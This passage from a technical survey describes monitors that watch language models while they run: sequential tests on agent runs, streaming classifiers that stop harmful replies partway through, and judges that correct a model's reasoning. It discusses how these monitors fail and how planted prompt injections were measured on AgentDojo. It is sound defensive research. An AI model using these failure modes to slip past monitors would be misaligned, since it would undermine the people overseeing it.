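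Nobody knows the two densities, so e-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step, it trains a simple classifier to predict the chance of success $g_t$ from the scores so far. If $\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance, $M_t$ is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

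The threshold $1/\alpha$ is safe only when the ratio is exact. A variant of it exceeded the target on several datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues tried, so their preferred version also calibrates the threshold. It records the highest $M_t$ in each sound calibration run and applies the binomial bound to those maxima. The proof works for any running total computed from the scores so far, so a designer can use this step with other rules too.

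They tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On HotpotQA, where each question takes several pieces of information to answer, they allowed a false alarm rate of 40%. E-valuator detected 78% of the failing runs with a false alarm rate of 31%. A plain threshold on the verifier's scores, calibrated in the same way, detected 36% with a false alarm rate of 12%. The comparison isn't quite like-for-like, because the plain threshold produced less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. The verifier wrote its probabilities as text. If these were mostly round numbers, the threshold's false alarm rate could only change in large jumps, which may be why it stayed so far below 40%.

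The monitor Chen and colleagues tested also bets, but on readable rules, such as one that fires when the agent repeats an action and the tool fails. They set $\alpha$ to 1%, yet the false alarm rate was 14% (3 of 22 runs). One reason is that their method also allows for up to 10% of sound runs tripping the rules unusually often. Even if everything else were estimated perfectly, it would only guarantee a rate of at most 11%, and the observed result is compatible with that limit. So the $\alpha$ in a sequential test is not always the false alarm rate users see.

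### The cumulative sum rule

An e-process has a long memory, which can be a handicap when a run goes well at first. In the example with low scores, ten good steps would shrink the total to about 0.001. The monitor would then need nine low scores in a row to raise an alarm, compared with three from a fresh start. (E-valuator may suffer less from this, since its classifiers can learn to give late scores more weight.)

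The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h.$$

Here $Z_t$ is the evidence from step $t$, positive if the step looks faulty and negative if it looks sound. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the logarithm of a probability ratio for $Z_t$ to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident. A simpler choice is the step's score minus a fixed amount.

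Suppose the signal is a suspicion score that averages 0.2 on sound runs. The designer adds a slack of 0.1, so that small fluctuations don't count, and sets $Z_t$ to the score minus 0.3. The alarm level $h$ is 0.6.

| Step | Run A: score | Run A: sum | Run B: score | Run B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 (alarm) |
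| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | – |

Run A has one spike, after which the sum falls. Run B never scores above 0.6, but its scores drift upwards and set off the alarm at step 4. If the spike is harmless and the drift is not, a fixed threshold of 0.7 would wrongly flag Run A and miss Run B. A large enough spike can still trigger CUSUM, and with these settings a single score of 0.9 or more would do so.

CUSUM also roughly estimates when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which looks for malicious additions to a prompt, uses the last time the sum was at zero as the estimated start. In run B, the sum was last at zero at step 1, so a monitor that can roll back would return to the end of that step.

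*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that resetting the sum to zero breaks the e-process guarantee, so the designer has to measure the false alarm rate on real runs. CUSUM will normally raise an alarm on a sound run if the run is long enough. A sensible way to set $h$ is to take the highest sum from each sound calibration run and apply the same binomial bound as before.

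CUSUM comes close to the shortest detection delay any rule can achieve if the probabilities in $Z_t$ are right and false alarms are rare. Those probabilities are hard to get right, however. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a made-up passage as the change to detect. One version of CUSUM in the paper, which assumed bell-shaped distributions for 33 features, took 41 tokens to react, far more than the theoretical minimum. Some monitors for agents also use CUSUM, including the one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026).

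### The simple threshold against e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with e-valuator, using the same scores and calibration runs for both. They first tested them on solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step. For harmful text, they used two datasets. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and Llama Guard scored these. The other dataset, FineHarm, provided single exchanges, which were scored by a small model trained to spot harm partway through a reply.

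False alarms stayed within the target almost everywhere. The exception was the version of e-valuator with the uncalibrated $1/\alpha$ threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. On MATH, the single threshold raised its correct alarms after about half the sequence, earlier than e-valuator did. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for a false alarm target of 20%:

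| Data | Detection: threshold | Detection: e-valuator | Delay: threshold | Delay: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On MATH, the threshold caught about as many wrong solutions and did so sooner, which is a real advantage. The red-teaming result is harder to interpret, since the threshold may look fast partly because it missed the conversations that turned harmful late, and missed conversations don't count towards its delay.

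If the monitor used its full 20% allowance, about 92% of its alarms would be correct on Mistral's solutions but only about 29% on Haiku's, because Haiku makes far fewer errors.

Sadhuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plain threshold generally detected fewer failures than e-valuator and detected them later. The two teams used different models and verifiers, which may explain the disagreement. A rule that uses the history of scores should do better when those scores are noisy, but has little to add when the verifier is good enough that one low score reliably indicates failure. The harmful-text results fit this explanation, since the threshold did well with the purpose-trained scorer on FineHarm and poorly with Llama Guard on the red-teaming data.

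In one test by Schirmer and colleagues, the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of rule. They replaced the process reward model's scores with the probabilities Mistral had given to the tokens it wrote, which take almost no extra compute to obtain. Each step's score was the log-probability of its least likely token. Near a 30% false alarm target, the detection rate was above 0.9 with the process reward model and around 0.5 with the token probabilities, whichever rule they used. A monitor that flagged 30% of runs at random would have a detection rate of 0.3.

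### What the guarantees leave open

All this is necessary even when a verifier's probabilities are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues show why with a made-up verifier that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and is right on average in both groups. In 100,000 runs, 495 of the first group and 500 of the second succeed. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the chance of success is below 1% flags every run in the first group, including the 495 that succeed, which are about half of all successful runs.

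Accurate probabilities are still useful. Abbas, in *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, tracks a model's reasoning with a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses about a hidden state and updates them as evidence arrives. Here the state includes whether the model is working normally, having an insight or backtracking. On grade-school mathematics, the filter ranked right and wrong solutions about as well as other strong methods (an AUROC of 0.850), but the average error in its confidence was 0.111, compared with about 0.305 for the best-ranking alternatives. On average, it classified a solution with 12% of the steps remaining, without becoming less accurate. A designer would still have to calibrate a threshold to promise a particular false alarm rate.

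The guarantees from calibration depend on future runs resembling the calibration runs. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads a tool result containing planted instructions and may follow them. The monitors used the text or the agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent would obey. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. At thresholds certified for a 10% false alarm rate, three monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. If the new cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%.

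Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found a similar problem in the related task of withholding doubtful answers to keep the error rate among the rest below a target. When Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the model's error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. Adjusting the thresholds as feedback came in didn't fix these failures, although it helped when conditions changed gradually. For cases where the mix of inputs changes in a known way, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose giving more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new ones. But an operator often won't know how the inputs have changed.

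A guarantee on the false alarm rate across all runs can also allow a high rate on some of them. In one AgentDojo result, a monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. There were only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the 14.3% is a very rough estimate, but nothing in the method would prevent false alarms from concentrating in one type of task.

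Calibration limits false alarms but does not improve the signal. An uninformative signal can meet a 10% false-alarm target by flagging 10% of sound runs and 10% of faulty ones. Even a signal with a high AUROC can be useless at a strict threshold. One of Gao's activation monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts on AgentDojo, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed the planted instructions. AUROC compares all faulty runs with all sound ones, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few sound runs that look most suspicious.

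This suggests training a monitor for the false alarm rate at which it will operate. Gao tried this on a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. Training for false alarm rates up to 10% lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and produced fewer false alarms. A version aimed at 5% lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

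## Stopping harmful text before it is finished

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a harmful sentence can reach the user before anything has checked it. A streaming moderator is a classifier that scores the reply after every token, or every few tokens, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Some streaming moderators are separate language models that process the text. Others are small add-ons that use the activations the writing model has already computed. Both kinds must run as fast as the model writes. A moderator that reprocessed a 1,000-token reply from the beginning at every token would process about 500,000 tokens, so efficient designs store their earlier computations and process each token once.

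A harder problem than speed is that people label whole replies as harmful or harmless, while a streaming moderator has to judge prefixes.

### Whole-reply labels and unfinished replies

Suppose two replies open with the same sentence about the chemicals in household bleach. One then explains safe storage, and the other explains how to produce a toxic gas. An annotator labels the first harmless and the second harmful. If the developer copies each label to every prefix of the reply, the shared opening counts once as harmless and once as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) points out that standard training then pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, even though it is harmless.

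Much of the difference between streaming moderators is whether they estimate how likely the finished reply is to be harmful or whether the text so far is already harmful. A score of 0.5 for an unfinished reply is a reasonable forecast of the final result, but a poor measure of whether the text is harmful yet.

Developers can avoid the contradictory labels by training only on complete replies, but then the classifier is not trained on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers this way and tested each twice. In the first test, the classifier scored the whole reply once. In the second, it scored every prefix, and the reply counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of prefixes. The researchers chose that number, between 1 and 10, to suit each classifier.

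| Classifier | False alarms: whole reply | False alarms: every prefix | Detection: whole reply | Detection: every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4B parameters | 3.1% | 9.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 3.2% | 12.4% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.9% | 20.8% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6.7% | 36.8% | 92.3% | 98.4% |

Detection held up in three of the four, but false alarms rose three- to elevenfold. Repeated checking can't explain all of the increase, because a 7B model that the same team trained for prefixes also checked every token and raised false alarms on only 2.3% of harmless replies.

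### Labelling individual words

That model, the Streaming Content Monitor, was trained on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and replies with labels for individual words. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful and every other word as harmless. This method is crude, but Li and colleagues had got worse results earlier when they asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. In the harmful replies, about 46% of sentences and 33% of words were labelled harmful.

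During training the monitor has two outputs, one that scores each token and one that scores the complete reply. An extra term in the loss keeps them consistent. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the score for the whole reply and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any token, the term is

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}).$$

One loss term trains the monitor to give at least one token a high harm score when the whole reply is harmful. If the whole reply scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the loss is 1.66, compared with 0.09 if some token scores 0.9. Without this term, the 7B model's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 92.4%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. The developers remove the whole-reply output before deployment, since the monitor then scores replies that are still being written.

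The monitor stops a reply after flagging $k$ tokens in total, consecutive or not. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered the detection rate from about 0.99 to 0.91. A service for children might therefore use a small $k$, while a customer-service bot might use a larger one.

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after seeing 18% of it. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. These numbers don't show how much harmful text got through, because that depends on where the harm began. If a reply had a long harmless introduction, stopping it after 18% could prevent any harmful text from appearing. But harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so many of the replies probably turned harmful almost immediately.

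### Doing without word labels

Labelling individual words takes a lot of work, and a developer who changes the content policy has to do it again. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns only from labels on whole replies. The monitor is a 20-million-parameter add-on that takes in the activations of the model it protects. It keeps a running memory of the evidence and learns how quickly new evidence should replace old.

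Kelp's loss function builds in an assumption about how replies go wrong, which is that they start out harmless and, once harmful, stay harmful. It trains the scores of the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and the scores of the last ten towards the label of the whole reply. In between there are no labels, only two penalties on the shape of the curve. One discourages changes of any kind, so that the score doesn't jump about. The other discourages falls. If $h_t$ is the harm score at token $t$, the second penalty is the average of

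$$\max(0,\; h_{t-1} - h_t).$$

A drop from 0.7 to 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.3, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 adds none. For a harmful reply, the curve with the lowest penalty starts low, rises once and ends high, and the position of the rise has to be determined from the activations. The assumption that replies start out harmless holds up well, since only 1.25% of the replies examined had their first harmful word within the first ten tokens.

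An experiment that removed parts of Kelp shows the whole-reply label problem most clearly. It measured F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. On replies to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, the monitor with the running memory but ordinary training scored 0.84 when only its verdict at the last token counted, but 0.51 when any token could stop the reply, as in real streaming use. Adding the special loss raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.83. The loss did not work by itself, since a simpler probe trained with it scored only 0.41 in streaming use. On a second dataset, S-Eval, the memory alone reached 0.90 in streaming use and the loss added only about 0.02, so the size of the problem varies a lot between datasets.

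A safety classifier can do better when it checks a reply in pieces than when it checks the whole reply at once. Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on complete WildGuard replies, scored 0.89 when it checked ten tokens at a time and 0.83 when it checked the whole reply. On S-Eval, it did worse checking ten tokens at a time, scoring 0.79 against 0.89 for the whole reply.

Kelp comes close to the Streaming Content Monitor on the dataset built for that monitor, with a detection rate of 99.1% and false alarms on 3.6% of harmless replies, compared with the monitor's 97.2% and 2.3%. In a test on the open model Qwen3-8B, replacing flagged replies with a refusal cut the share of harmful replies from 16.5% to 2.0%. But Kelp is harder to move between models than a separate classifier. Training it on replies from a close relative of the protected model worked nearly as well as training it on the model's own replies,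 but training it on replies from a Llama model gave noticeably worse results.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, train no streaming classifier. They argue that a moderator built for complete replies must already build up evidence of harm as it processes the text. They look for this evidence with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The autoencoder needs training, but not on safety labels, and developers can often download one.

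The procedure needs a set of complete conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe. For every feature, it takes the highest activation in each conversation and then compares the two groups:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for feature $j$ and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, so a high $s_j$ means the feature is reliably stronger in unsafe text. NExT-Guard keeps roughly the top 32 features. As the reply comes in, it multiplies each feature's current activation by $s_j$, adds up the results and stops the reply if the total passes a threshold.

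These tests mainly compared NExT-Guard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of streaming moderators from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained on token labels that larger models generated. Across three sets of replies, NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3 (out of 100), and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model had 77.0. NExT-Guard's whole lead comes from one set, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the Qwen model scored 63.7. It was 3.4 points behind on one of the remaining sets and 0.2 ahead on the other. The two methods are probably about equal, which is still a good result for NExT-Guard because it needs no token labels.

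### Stopping too early

Fang and colleagues also tested whether monitors stop replies at the right place. They chose 300 replies in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate, and human annotators marked the first unsafe token in each. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like the human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, which were both trained on token labels, stopped more of the replies near the beginning, before any unsafe text appeared.

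Fang and colleagues blame keywords. Token labels could cause this, especially labels like FineHarm's. If a harmful sentence describes mixing a powder with water in a bottle, the labels mark "mixing", "powder", "water" and "bottle" as harmful. The harm lies in the combination, but the monitor learns from labels on separate words, so words that often appear in harmful sentences get high scores everywhere. A rule that stops the reply after one or a few flagged tokens then cuts it off before the rest of the sentence can show that those words were harmless. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply about preventing overdoses that a monitor cuts off at the word "overdose".

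Only a handful of worked examples support this explanation, and another is possible. The Streaming Content Monitor receives the user's prompt, and its training encourages it to predict the rest of the reply. If a user asks for something dangerous and the reply begins by agreeing, the monitor may stop it early because it correctly predicts that unsafe text will follow. All 300 replies did contain unsafe text, so stopping any of them early deprived the user of little. The comparison was also between overall distributions of stopping points, which can match even if the stopping points for individual replies differ.

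Stopping a reply early is a mistake if the rest would have been harmless, and the FreoStream experiments measured how often this happens. They used harmless prompts that sound sensitive, with GPT-4o writing the replies. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly blocked 28.4% of the replies on average, while a related model of the same size that judged the prompt and the complete reply together wrongly blocked 17.1%. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies, the rates were 19.4% and 15.7%. Researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates in everyday use would be far lower, but the gap suggests that judging unfinished text leads to more wrongly blocked replies.

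When FreoStream's basic monitor flags a token, a second copy of the same model, with a small trained add-on, writes a short prediction of how the reply will continue. This verifier then reasons about the text so far together with the prediction, and judges whether the reply is safe. The system blocks the reply only if both the monitor and the verifier judge it unsafe. To train the verifier, the researchers cut replies off at random points and had GPT-4o summarise what came next and explain whether it was safe. They discarded summaries that did not match the real continuation.

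With GPT-4o writing the replies, this cut wrongful blocking from 28.4% to 7.2%, and removing the verifier raised it to 28.7%. The share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded also fell, from 17.2% to 12.5%. The verifier can only cancel alarms, so it can't have caused this second improvement, which came from further training of the basic monitor. That training takes the update from the reasoning examples and keeps only the part that points in the same direction as the update from ordinary safety examples. Taken literally, this changes the size of each training step but not its direction, so the gain may come mostly from the extra safety examples.

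Of these four monitors, only the Streaming Content Monitor has a published average for the share of text seen before stopping. The onset comparison suggests that a low share shouldn't be the goal. The false alarm rate and the detection delay, counted from the first harmful word, would be more informative.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Companies with millions of users need far lower false alarm rates than these. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and a second scores the reply at every token and stops it if a score passes the threshold. Language models generate training examples for both classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

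The second classifier learns to forecast. At each prefix, its training target is the label of the complete reply, so it runs into the shared-opening problem directly. The remedy was to change what counts as the prediction. If $z_t$ is the classifier's raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, the prediction in training is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau).$$

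The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first each token has its own prediction, which makes learning stable. By the end, the prediction is the highest probability so far, which matches practical use, where a lower score later can't undo the decision to stop a reply. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only when it is confident about the whole reply.

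An early prototype of the classifiers was very hard to defeat but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, trained on text about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of disguised requests of kinds it had not seen in training, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%.

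Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor in which a single classifier now checks the prompt and the reply together, because some replies look harmless until one knows the question. A linear probe on the protected model's own activations does most of the screening. They estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

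A probe's score can spike on a single odd token, so the system smooths the scores, which reduces false alarms but delays detection by a few tokens. In training, the score at each point is the average over the last 16 tokens. In use, it is a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which needs less memory. Suppose that harmless tokens score −2 and the alarm level is 0. One stray token with a score of 8 raises the 16-token average only to about −1.4, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If the text turns harmful and every token now scores 3, the average passes 0 after seven tokens.

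The loss function also changes, and this time it deals with the shared opening more directly. It weights the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. Take a harmful reply with smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three points. The last point gets 99.7% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for having called the opening harmless. On a harmless reply, the weight goes to whichever point looked most suspicious, which is where a false alarm would occur. The probe is therefore free to recognise harm when it arrives, and doesn't have to predict it from the first word. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attempts, and using both worked best.

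The last change is a cascade. The probe, which takes little compute, scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more compute-intensive classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Because a flag from the probe usually just sends the exchange to the classifier, the probe's threshold can be low enough to catch most harmful text without refusing many harmless requests. Combining the two scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

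| System | Compute, relative to the previous system | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier for prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the improvement when they compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published a year earlier. The older figure came from a different version of the classifiers and reflects about 19 extra refusals in a small sample. In the like-for-like comparison in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less often.

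The saving in compute is much larger. If the previous system increased the compute needed to run the model by about a quarter, as in the 2025 paper, the new one increases it by a little under 1%, although the models involved have changed. The saving did not weaken the safeguards. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, a quarter of the previous system's rate.

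### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for a different task, building probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes score the user's prompt rather than the model's reply, but their main difficulty would also affect a monitor for long replies.

A probe that averages its score over all tokens works on short prompts but can miss attacks in long ones, because a few harmful lines among several hundred thousand tokens barely change the average. Such a probe, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks in very long ones. A more flexible probe that learns which tokens to weight missed 88%. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times the resources. A less demanding solution was to average scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and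 use the highest average in the prompt. With this rule, the probe missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's smoothed score also avoids being diluted by text from thousands of tokens earlier.

Google's cascade accepts the probe's result when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Anthropic's system sends every suspicious case to the second stage, even those with very high scores. This uses more compute per alarm but protects users when the probe gives harmless text a very high score.

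Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in the test set and 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, where legitimate and malicious requests look very similar. Google now runs probes informed by this work in its public Gemini products. The researchers did not test whether the probes could flag a reply while the model was still writing it.

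### Showing text at once or holding it back

A provider also has to decide when to show the user each token. In the speed test for Kelp, the model wrote 1,024 tokens in 22.7 seconds, or about 45 tokens per second. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, bringing the total to 23.1 seconds, a difference no reader would notice. The test used fairly slow software, and the same delay would be a larger share of the total on a faster system. Anthropic's compute figures don't translate directly into delay, because a classifier can run alongside the model without making the user wait.

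If the provider shows every token immediately, the user sees everything up to the alarm. With the seven-token lag from the smoothing example, that includes about seven tokens of harmful text. Under the Streaming Content Monitor's rule with $k$ set to 10, it would be about 14 words, since roughly 70% of the words in a harmful FineHarm sentence count as harmful. The provider can delete the text afterwards, but the user may already have read or copied it.

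At the other extreme, the provider can withhold the reply until a moderator has checked all of it. The user then never sees the harmful text that the moderator catches, and the moderator can check complete text, which most moderators handle best. But at the speed above, the user would wait about 23 seconds before seeing any text.

A small buffer can keep most harmful text from the user with little delay. If the display runs 20 tokens behind the model, the reply starts less than half a second late, and any alarm raised within 20 tokens of the first harmful word comes before the user sees that word. The buffer must be at least as long as the monitor's lag, including any delay from batching. A classifier that checks ten tokens at a time, for example, may not start checking a token until nine more have been generated. A small buffer doesn't help when the harm becomes apparent only after several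 paragraphs.

A second check complicates this because it takes time. FreoStream's verifier can generate up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, and the reply continues meanwhile. If the display continues too, the user may read the flagged passage before the verdict arrives. A provider could pause the display only when the first stage raises a flag. In a cascade like Anthropic's, this would briefly pause about one exchange in 18.

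How much text to hold back before showing it to the user depends on the kind of harm. A single abusive sentence does harm as soon as someone reads it, so letting even a few words through matters. Sharma and colleagues worry about people who need long, detailed and reliable answers to many technical questions, and the first few words of a blocked answer are of little use to them. However, the system must reliably stop the output once a reply is flagged. During Anthropic's tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one tester's report looked at first like a complete defeat of the system.

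## Reading the written reasoning and inserting corrections

Cutting off a harmful reply solves the problem, but cutting off a mathematics solution leaves the user without an answer. When the fault lies in the reasoning, the monitor should ideally get the model back on course, and it can do this in plain text. Because each new token depends on the text so far, a sentence that a monitor adds to the working, or deletes from it, can change the rest of the run. (This only works well if the written reasoning is a fairly faithful record of how the model reaches its answer, which it isn't always.)

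### A second model that checks each paragraph

In the most direct design, one language model checks each paragraph of another model's reasoning as it is written. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* works this way and stops the run at the first paragraph it judges faulty. Its prompt contains a list of nine types of reasoning error and an instruction to judge only the newest paragraph. Any capable model can be the checker without special training.

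The main test used 450 finished pieces of reasoning in which annotators had marked the first error. With Gemini 3 Flash as the checker, the monitor identified the marked step in 87.11% of them, compared with 84.88% for the best checker in an earlier version of the paper. A process reward model scored 68.00%, and GPT-4o with a prompt for spotting hallucinations scored 36.22%. On 193 sound solutions, the Gemini checker raised two false alarms and the process reward model raised seven. The hallucination prompt flagged 84% of the sound solutions, too many for it to be useful as an alarm.

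Without the list of error types, Gemini's score fell to 63.11%. Nearly all of that drop came from loops, digressions and premature conclusions. On loops, the score fell from 94% to 2%. The test contains as many loops as calculation errors, but loops hardly ever occur among natural errors on olympiad-level mathematics. When the scores are weighted by how often each type occurs naturally, the monitor gets about 88% with the list and 85% without it. The list therefore helps mainly against attacks that cause loops and digressions. With the list, every checker did worst on forgotten conditions, finding the right step in only 34% to 50% of cases, probably because a forgotten condition leaves no wrong sentence to point to.

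Running a monitor on finished reasoning can test whether it diagnoses errors, but not whether its corrections work. A live test on 100 grade-school questions came closer to testing correction. One attack, which plants corrupted examples in the prompt, made DeepSeek-V3.2 answer wrongly 78% of the time, and the monitor reduced this to zero. But a halted run gives no answer, so a monitor that halted every run would also have reduced wrong answers to zero. The live test used GPT-4o as the checker, while the published false alarm rate is for Gemini. The test also didn't measure how often the model would have found the right answer if it had gone back to the last sound step and continued.

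Stopping generation is a good enough response to a runaway loop. An attack that locks a small reasoning model into repetition kept it running for over 428 seconds, and the monitor ended such runs in under 4 seconds. In one case, though, the looping text contained no blank lines, so the monitor treated the loop as one paragraph and didn't check it until the end. That run took 50 seconds with the monitor and 42 without it.

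### SOMA's reminders and takeovers

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that first inserts a reminder and forces an ending only if the behaviour that prompted the reminder continues. The reasoning model pauses for a check about every 256 tokens. Before pausing, it continues to the next line break so that the judge doesn't get half a line. This adds at most 128 tokens, so text without line breaks can't hold up the check.

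At each pause, Jev, a judging model from TypeSafe AI, reads the question and the most recent reasoning, up to 2,048 tokens in total. It also receives a statement about the reasoning and returns the probability that the statement is true. It writes no text, which keeps the call fast.

Qian and colleagues wrote one statement for each of two faults. The statement for overthinking is that the model has reached a final answer and keeps checking it without naming a specific concern. The statement for unanswerable questions is that the model has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to give a definite answer. The judge can assess both from the text without knowing the right answer. Each statement stops being true once the model corrects the fault, so later scores show whether a reminder worked.

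The controller converts each probability $p$ into evidence, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and adds it up with the cumulative sum rule. A probability above 50% raises the running total, and one below 50% lowers it. When the total first rises above zero, the controller inserts a reminder and resets the total. If the total then reaches a threshold $h$, the controller takes over. If it falls back to zero first, the controller inserts a new reminder the next time it rises.

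In one run with a threshold of 4, Qwen3-8B had to evaluate a fraction with numerator 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 34 and denominator 3 + 6 + 9 + …, which has no last term.

| Tokens written | Judge's probability | Running total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.63 | 0.53 | Reminder; total reset to 0 |
| 645 | 0.85 | 1.73 | – |
| 925 | 0.88 | 3.73 | – |
| 1,309 | 0.94 | 6.48 | Takeover |

SOMA reminded the model to check whether the problem gave everything needed to solve it. The model again wrote that a term was missing, but kept guessing what it might be. In the takeover, SOMA then inserted a sentence declaring the problem unanswerable, ended the reasoning, filled in "I don't know" as the answer and let the model write the explanation. The run took 1,392 tokens. Without SOMA, the model wrote 6,148 and answered ⅔, assuming that both sums had 17 terms.

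For overthinking, the takeover ends the reasoning and gives the model up to 64 tokens to write its answer.

### Choosing the threshold

The model can ignore a reminder, but it can't undo a takeover. Qian and colleagues therefore calibrate $h$ separately for each combination of judge, reasoning model and fault. They use 200 practice questions for each fault and define the harm done by a threshold as

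$$L(h) = \sum_{q} c_0(q)\,\bigl(1 - c_h(q)\bigr).$$

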